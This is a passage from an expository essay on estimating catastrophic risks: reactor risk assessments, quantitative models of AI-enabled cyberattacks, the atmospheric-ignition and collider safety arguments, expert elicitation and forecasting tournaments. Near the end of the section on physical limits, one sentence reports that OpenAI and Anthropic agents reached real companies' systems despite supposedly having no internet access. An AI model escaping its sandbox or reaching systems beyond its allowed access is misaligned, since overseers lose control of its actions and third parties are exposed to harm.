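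The model shows how analysts could make nearly correct assumptions about each step and still badly underestimate the largest accidents, but it does not show that they made this mistake. Its steps do not correspond to specific valves or barriers, and Sornette and colleagues chose the values to fit the two curves. The predicted tail could also be too thin because the analysts left out an initiating event, such as an unexpectedly high tsunami.

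### What defenders of the method say

Specialists reply that critics are often comparing a partial estimate with the total risk. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. If an assessment excludes earthquakes and floods, a meltdown caused by a flood does not show that its calculations were wrong. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means nobody should present such an estimate as the total risk of a meltdown.

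Defenders also point out that reactors change after accidents. After Three Mile Island, operators received new emergency instructions and full-scale simulators of their own control rooms. Wheatley and colleagues compiled data on 174 accidents and found that those costing more than $20 million had become much less frequent since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. By 2015 there was roughly one such accident a year among the world's 388 operating reactors.

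However, the largest losses did not shrink along with the typical ones. The median cost of such an accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents. Safety measures seem to have prevented many moderate accidents but done less to limit the worst ones. Better reporting of small accidents may explain some of the fall in the median.

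Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, and a 50 percent chance of one as costly as Fukushima within fifty. They describe the uncertainty in these estimates as "tremendous". No accident on either scale had happened by 2025, which was as likely as not under the first forecast. There have been too few large accidents for statistics to replace a model of the plant, but statistics can show when the model's total risk estimate is implausible.

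### Risk models for AI

Researchers have recently begun to build similar models for AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and attacks on infrastructure. Each model estimates the yearly damage by combining four quantities:

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

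Suppose that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, that 2 percent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four quantities by half, the total rises about fivefold, to $101 million. Someone who looked at only one of the four changes would miss most of the increase.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. They first estimate the risk with little or no use of AI, based on reports of past attacks, case studies and expert review. They then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each quantity from its range of estimates and combines the values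 to produce a distribution of possible damage.

Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one of the nine models. They gave their figures separately, discussed their disagreements and then revised their figures. For the other eight, the researchers used language models instructed to act as experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI, and higher still with a system that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. AI has improved considerably since these estimates, so the estimate for the stronger system is probably more relevant now. No single quantity explained most of the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

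The inputs vary greatly in quality. The figures for attacks without AI have some basis in data, although victims do not report every attack. The estimates of how AI changes each quantity are judgements, and so is the assumed link between a benchmark score and success against a real target. The human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and they disagreed more when the benchmark tasks were harder. The language models usually predicted smaller increases and expressed more confidence. This is no reason to trust their estimates more, because nobody has yet compared those estimates with actual attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

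Errors in the inputs can also have a common cause. Suppose each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by up to a factor of about nine. But if the experts overestimate how useful AI is to hackers, they may overestimate all four quantities, and the total could then be 81 times too high. Drawing random values for each quantity separately would not reveal this.

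*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models have to rely heavily on expert judgement because there are few precedents. It points out that the NRC also uses expert judgement for reactors. But reactor analysts can combine their judgements with long records of how pumps and valves fail, whereas AI risk models have much less data of this kind.

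Probabilistic risk assessment works best when analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that language models work in open-ended settings, make decisions in ways that are hard to inspect, and can fail in ways that hide their errors. It concludes that the traditional method is a poor fit for AI unless researchers adapt it considerably. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes an adaptation that also covers broader harms to society, whereas traditional assessments often concentrate on technical failures.

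Deliberate attacks are even harder to model because attackers, unlike a faulty reactor pump, can look for the weakest part of a system and try another route if one step fails. The number of attackers also depends partly on the chance of success, since more people may attempt a type of attack if AI makes it more likely to succeed. Analysts can include these effects, but they then need to estimate how people will respond to tools that few people have used.

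The models can still be useful when the totals are unreliable. Murray and colleagues hope that specific numbers will help experts find where they disagree. A model can also show which step most limits attackers, so researchers know what to test. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* raises the possibility that attackers without AI rarely manage to move from one part of a large system to another. If so, we would learn more from measuring how much AI helps with that step than from improving the estimates for steps attackers can already do.

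## Setting limits on a risk from scientific theory

Risk models for reactors and cyberattacks combine the rates at which parts fail or attackers succeed. No such rates exist for some feared catastrophes, such as a nuclear explosion igniting the air or a particle collider destroying the planet. Physicists have tried to set upper limits on these risks by showing that known laws of nature forbid the catastrophe, or that the same kind of event has already happened many times in nature without harm. If they are sound, such arguments can support far lower limits than any harm record could.

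### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, when a few physicists at Berkeley were working on the idea of an atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy, and if that energy made more nitrogen react, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe described what followed. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did some calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later made more thorough calculations at Los Alamos.

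Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report numbered LA-602, dated 1946, a year after the first bomb test. For the burning to spread, each newly heated region must gain energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses energy. Hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without heating the air next to it. The *safety factor* compares the two rates:

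$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{energy lost to radiation}}{\text{energy gained from reactions}}.$$

If it is above 1 at every temperature, the air cools faster than it burns and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed the worst case, that they react whenever they touch. They also assumed that all the energy released stays where the reaction happens. Even under these assumptions, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. But the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees.

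That is a thin margin for a calculation with so many unknowns. But it applies only at a temperature that no bomb of the time could have produced in enough air to matter. More than a thousand tonnes of uranium would have had to fission completely, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than a kilogram. In such a large ball of hot air, escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off more of their energy.

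*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) notes that the report ends by leaving open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. The report calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated what it would take for a nuclear bomb to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons.

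### Where "three in a million" came from

In a 1959 magazine article, written after talking to Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Popular accounts often present the three-in-a-million limit as the scientists' estimate of the chance.

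Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. LA-602 compares energy gains with energy losses and contains no probability of catastrophe. Kent asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague in 2000. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Bethe had earlier written that ignition is "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". A note that Horgan added to the interview gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of the original.

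Compton never corrected Buck's article, so Kent thinks Compton probably did say something like what it reported. If so, the number is evidence of how much risk Compton was willing to accept, not of how large the risk was.

### Collisions that nature has already made

Particle colliders raised a similar question about less familiar physics. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared that it might cause empty space to change to a more stable state, and that this change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The fear that received the most attention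 at RHIC was that a collision might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert any nucleus it touched into more of itself.

No collider had a record before it started, but cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with the Earth since it formed. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that about 250,000 cosmic rays strike the Earth every second in collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's, which makes more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ in 4.5 billion years. The LHC's two main detectors were expected to produce about $2 \times 10^{17}$ collisions in total over the machine's life, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 full LHC programmes.

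By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless repetitions would put the risk of one more below about 1 in 33,000. That would not be very reassuring when the whole planet is at stake, so physicists also count collisions elsewhere. Because the Sun has a far larger surface, it has been through the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe together have been through about $10^{31}$.

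Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used the same reasoning for empty space. Cosmic rays have made about $10^{47}$ comparable collisions close enough for us to have felt the effects, and RHIC was due to make about $2 \times 10^{11}$ in ten years. If none of nature's collisions did any harm, the chance that one of RHIC's would is at most about

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11}}{10^{47}} = 2 \times 10^{-36}.$$

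Nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom allow for this in their argument from the Earth's late formation, which still puts the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year.

### The difference between fast and slow particles

Cosmic-ray collisions differ from collider collisions in the speed of what they produce. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary particle, whatever they create flies forward at nearly the speed of light, whereas the product of two equal beams meeting head-on in a collider may be almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break apart before it could stop inside the Moon, and a fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth, but slow ones might stay. The Earth and Moon could therefore have survived cosmic rays even if colliders were dangerous.

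For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, tiny lumps of it lasted long enough, those lumps had a negative charge that attracted nuclei, and a collider could make them. They considered each condition unlikely. As a further check, they used the Moon, which has iron on its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei there about $10^{28}$ times, at energies typical of older accelerators, without destroying the Moon. To derive a limit for RHIC from this, they had to make assumptions about how fast strangelets would move and which nuclei could produce them.

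Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to avoid the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, some of them almost head-on, as RHIC's beams do. Any slow strangelets these collisions made would drift into gas clouds, end up inside new stars and eventually make those stars explode. Astronomers would notice if there were 50% more exploding stars. This limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to about $10^{-19}$ per collision. RHIC was due to make $2 \times 10^{10}$ collisions a year, so the limit is 2 in a billion per year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

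Jaffe and colleagues point out a gap even in this argument. If strangelets decayed after, say, a second, those in space would vanish long before reaching a star, while one made at RHIC might have time to do damage.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, made a more thorough case for the LHC's safety. Quantum theory implies that a black hole made from particles should decay back into particles almost at once, as Stephen Hawking predicted. Giddings and Mangano then considered what would happen if this were wrong. Most of the black holes would be electrically charged, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. So only a black hole that was both stable and uncharged could be dangerous.

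Some theories with extra dimensions predict that gravity is much stronger than usual within a certain distance, and how fast an uncharged black hole would grow depends on that distance. If it is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth within the Sun's lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have created black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes, but astronomers see such stars that are over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so the Earth would not be in danger at any distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, so most errors in those assumptions would make the real margin wider.

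Neither collider has harmed the planet. *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) looks back on 25 years of discoveries at RHIC. But by the rule of three, 25 years without harm only rule out a risk above about 12 percent a year. The limit from exploding stars, which was available before RHIC started, is tens of millions of times lower.

RHIC did help by testing the physics behind the safety case. Its collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of making a strangelet in such heat to that of making an ice cube in a furnace.

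### Limits and expected deaths

Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent objects that their limit does not support this. Over 500 million years, a limit of 2 in a billion per year adds up to 1, so it is consistent with a good chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

Kent's broader criticism is that a limit of 1 in 50 million sounds tiny only until one considers what is at stake. With 6 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths at the limit is

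$$2 \times 10^{-8} \times 6 \times 10^{9} = 120.$$

The other published limits for ten years of RHIC vary widely, depending on how cautious the assumptions are.

| Evidence for the limit | Highest chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Rate of exploding stars, if strangelets destroy a star quickly | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
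| Rate of exploding stars, if they destroy it slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

A limit shows only that a higher risk would have left traces that astronomers do not see, so it does not forecast deaths. The limits would be the same if the true risk were zero, as accepted physics implies. Kent suggests asking whether we would run the experiment if we knew that the risk was equal to the limit. No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so that limit cannot justify the experiment by itself. Multiplying the risk by the world's population is the ordinary way to compare a small chance of a large loss with a certain smaller one, though Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who calculated the limit, called it "absurd". By the same method, Compton's three in a million would have meant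 about 7,000 expected deaths in 1945.

The criticism applies to anyone who relies on the limits alone. Jaffe, Busza and their co-authors did this in the first version of their review, where they described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they removed such remarks and stressed that their confidence came from theory. That position is reasonable, but the case for the experiment's safety then depends on how likely the theory is to be wrong.

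### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose experts calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $p$ the chance of catastrophe if it is sound, and $q$ the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The full chance is

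$$p\,(1-f) + q f.$$

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the experts had calculated that the catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

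The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. One statistical study of medical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The argument from exploding stars takes about 30 steps, and if each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument has about a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one.

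Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into errors of calculation, theory and modelling. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the nineteenth century when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years without knowing that radioactivity heats the planet.

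Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, is the most worrying example because the people involved were experts who knew the stakes were high. The bomb exploded on 1 March 1954 with a force of 15 megatons, but its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They had treated lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, as inert. Fast neutrons in the explosion split it and produced more fusion fuel. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

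The designers understood nuclear physics well but had left a reaction out of their model. An error of this size, a factor of two to four, would have eliminated the smallest safety factor in LA-602. The atmosphere would still have been safe, because no bomb could have heated enough air to the temperature at which that factor applied. LA-602 also assumed that nitrogen reacts as readily as possible, which made the real danger less likely to exceed the estimate.

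Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that the safety case for the LHC also changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that under some theories the LHC could. A 2003 CERN study concluded that any black holes would evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation cast doubt on it. The work on dense stars followed in 2008.

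Johnson suspects that the physicists were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they already held. Most of the people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked there, and one of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". He said this was because the cosmic-ray argument can be used to answer every new speculation. The history suggests that safety arguments fail far more often than 1 time in 1,000. But it also suggests that a failed argument need not mean much danger, since there were other reasons to think the collider was safe.

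### Whether the formula proves too much

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though it seems to, since any proof that doing so won't destroy the world might be flawed. They say there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to bring disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

The formula also shows that a possible flaw in a safety argument matters only when we would have had some reason to worry without the argument. If someone found a mistake in our proof that pencils are safe, we would still think they are safe. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is then practically zero, so the second term adds almost nothing. There was some reason to worry about the first atomic bomb and, to a lesser extent, about colliders.

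This makes the result depend heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at 1 in a million, instead of 1 in 1,000, gets a total of only 2 in a billion. Experience cannot settle the disagreement, because a thousand experiments that each carried a 1 in a million risk would have a 99.9 percent chance of all passing safely.

Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They said nobody had made a case that it was that low, though they did not claim that it was higher.

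### Why independent arguments help

A second argument can still limit the risk if the first is flawed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Assuming the same 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe when no argument is sound, the total risk falls from about 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion.

But arguments can fail for the same reason, just as a reactor's pumps can. If a tenth of the flaws in one argument would also undermine the other, the second argument loses most of its benefit, because both fail about 1 time in 10,000 and the total risk is about 1 in 10 million.

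Giddings and Mangano's reasons for dismissing black holes are only partly independent. A black hole would decay for much the same quantum reasons that it would lose its charge, so one error could affect both steps. The evidence from dense stars is more valuable because it comes from astronomy and still applies if the black holes never decay, though it needs its own assumptions about how black holes move through matter and grow. An outside team that tried to find a danger, instead of confirming that there was none, could also catch mistakes. Ord and colleagues recommend such a team, but Johnson notes that it would be hard to find particle physicists with no ties to the LHC.

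### Which technologies suit this method

The method works best when a catastrophe depends on a few physical quantities and experiments have tested the laws that govern them. Burning the atmosphere would require nuclear reactions to release more energy than escapes as radiation, and physicists can calculate both. Astronomers can likewise rule out a collision with a particular asteroid by measuring its orbit. If the theory is less complete, as with strangelets, natural particle collisions can provide some of the missing evidence, but only if they resemble the artificial ones in the ways that affect the risk.

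Limits on the risk from engineered microbes are harder to derive from theory. Natural mutation has produced an enormous number of variants, but a laboratory can combine changes that evolution would rarely produce together. Biologists also cannot reliably calculate from a new microbe's genes how far it would spread among people.

Scientific theory mostly cannot set limits on the risk from AI. An AI system could do great harm without breaking any physical law, and researchers have no equation that relates a model's size or training to the worst it could do. Nature provides no close precedent either. Humans are intelligent, but nobody can make a million copies of one person and set them to work on the same task, as could be done with an AI system.

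Physics limits some things an AI system can do. The system cannot run without chips and electricity, for example, or send data from a computer that has no connection to anything else. But such a limit helps only if the real system matches its description. The description was wrong for the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that got into real companies' systems, which were supposed to have no internet access.

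## Asking experts and forecasters

When neither a harm record nor physics can bound a risk, governments often ask experts how likely it is. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled specialists about reactor accidents in the 1950s, but it had no way to tell whether they were good at such estimates. Researchers have since learned to test experts on questions with known answers. These tests work well for ordinary quantities, but much less well for catastrophes that have never happened.

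### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known test in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain how it works in *Expert Elicitation*. Experts answer the questions the analyst cares about, along with *calibration questions*, which come from the same field and have answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median and a 90 percent range, with a 5 percent chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5 percent chance that it lies above.

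Suppose two experts each answer ten calibration questions, and the analyst counts where the true values fall.

| | Below the range | In the range, below the median | In the range, above the median | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Expert B's ranges missed half of the true values. To measure how bad that is, the analyst calculates

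$$T = 2N\sum_k s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $s_k$ is the share of true values in each column and $p_k$ is the share that should be there. The *calibration score* is roughly the chance that an expert whose ranges were exactly right would get a $T$ at least this large through bad luck. Expert A has a $T$ of 1.5 and a score of 0.68. Expert B has a $T$ of 10.6 and a score of 0.014.

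An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so a second score, for *information*, rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's answer with one that spreads the probability evenly over every plausible value. Expert A, whose ranges always cover the middle half of the plausible values, would score 0.37, and expert B, whose ranges always cover the middle fifth, would score 1.15.

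The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores, which gives 0.25 for A and 0.016 for B, and sets the weights in proportion, so A gets 94 percent of the weight and B gets 6 percent. If A puts the chance of a dam failure at 10 percent and B puts it at 1 percent, the combined estimate is 9.5 percent, whereas a plain average would be 5.5 percent. Analysts often give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below some cutoff.

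### What the validation studies found

Most experts do badly on calibration. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report worse results from a World Health Organization study of foodborne diseases, where only 4 of 72 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. The experts answered online and had never used the method before, which may partly explain the low scores.

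Experts who gave narrower ranges for their estimates tended to be less accurate, so it is a mistake to trust whoever sounds most certain. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

In the food study, giving every expert equal weight produced accurate combined estimates but very wide ranges. Weighting experts by their performance raised the average information score from 0.52 to 1.14, with a modest loss of accuracy.

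Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80 percent of each study's calibration questions and scored the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, a result with about a one in five million probability of happening by chance.

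*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an early comparison for judging the method by its own formula and on the same questions used to set the experts' weights. The newer test answers half of this objection, because it used fresh questions but kept the formula. Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the estimates were from the true values, which the formula does not reward. The plain average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the true value as the performance-weighted estimate.

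A more recent criticism is that calibration questions are often related. If an analyst asks about economic growth in ten countries and a recession hits them all, a good expert can miss ten times because of one surprise. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated experts whose ranges were exactly right and found that a test meant to reject 5 percent of them could reject up to 68 percent. Calleo estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

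For catastrophes, the method's main limitation is that it tests experts' 90 percent ranges but not their very small probabilities. An expert who gives something a 1 in 1,000 chance could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without ten or twenty questions revealing the error. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the real rate was no higher than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent claims of that kind, none of which came true.

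The questions experts are asked about a risk also have to resemble the questions used to test them. Colson and Cooke say that the method suits quantities someone could measure in principle, such as how toxic a new substance is to people. They add that when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, there may be nobody with the expertise to predict it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

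From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament to estimate risks without precedent. The 169 participants included 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The other 80 were *superforecasters*, people who had done unusually well in earlier contests to predict events up to about two years ahead. The organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to a shared estimate.

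*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes four stages of forecasting. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged each team of experts with a team of superforecasters. Finally, everyone saw other groups' arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts after each stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

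Nobody can be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030 and for persuasive arguments. They also used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends this method for questions that are hard to score in the ordinary way. It gives people a reason to think hard about such questions, but it also rewards them for predicting any mistake the whole group shares.

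The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, since even the Black Death took decades to kill so many. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

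| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.6% | 8% |

The views hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even though they could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, because they would not face embarrassing feedback on such distant forecasts. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not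 about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The format may have been part of the problem. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on the main disagreements about AI.

Astral Codex Ten argues that experts and superforecasters agreed wherever there was good past data and split only over things that had never happened. This is true for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies. It is less true for pandemics, where the experts' forecast was 2.2 times the superforecasters' for natural pathogens and 2.6 times for engineered ones. The gap was almost as large for natural pathogens despite centuries of records on plagues, perhaps because people disagree about how much modern medicine has changed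 the danger.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the other group. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results of three tests of AI models and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

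| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four of these results occurred because language models improved faster than expected. Counted as a single result, they favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 3 to 1. Treating them as independent would inflate that ratio to about 65 to 1. Calleo found the same problem with related calibration questions.

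The experts also expected fast progress in green technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, and the simple rules do well on those. Track records in general therefore call for caution, because someone who always predicts no change will have an excellent record until a catastrophe happens. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's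 forecast, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with views about any of the long-term risks, so it could not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, as the organisers had hoped. The AI results are evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but that was only part of the disagreement. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median forecast of extinction from AI rose from 0.38 to 1 percent, still well below the experts' 3 percent. Much of the remaining gap must come from different views about what such systems would do, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

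The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. Even the final answer may do little to show which group was right. If someone starts out thinking the two groups are equally likely to be right about catastrophe, and the world reaches 2100 without one, they should raise the chance that the superforecasters were right only from 50 to 53 percent.

### Newer forecasts about AI

Some later studies cover dangers that are easier to define. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, based on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

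Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests showed that an OpenAI model had probably reached it already. The timing forecast could therefore be checked almost at once, and it was probably wrong. The 1.5 percent estimate remains untested, because even at that rate most decades would pass without such an epidemic.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6 percent in the summer of 2022 to 15 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But when the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few of the tournament's participants in May 2023, most kept their original views.

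Good forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but an estimate that more than doubles in about a year was very uncertain to begin with.

### The case against using these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can justify a probability with a reference class, such as similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no class of past events is close enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can justify the probability of a large asteroid impact with a theory relating asteroids' size to how often they strike, which they can check against thousands of small impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society gradually, but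 this argument does not depend on that.

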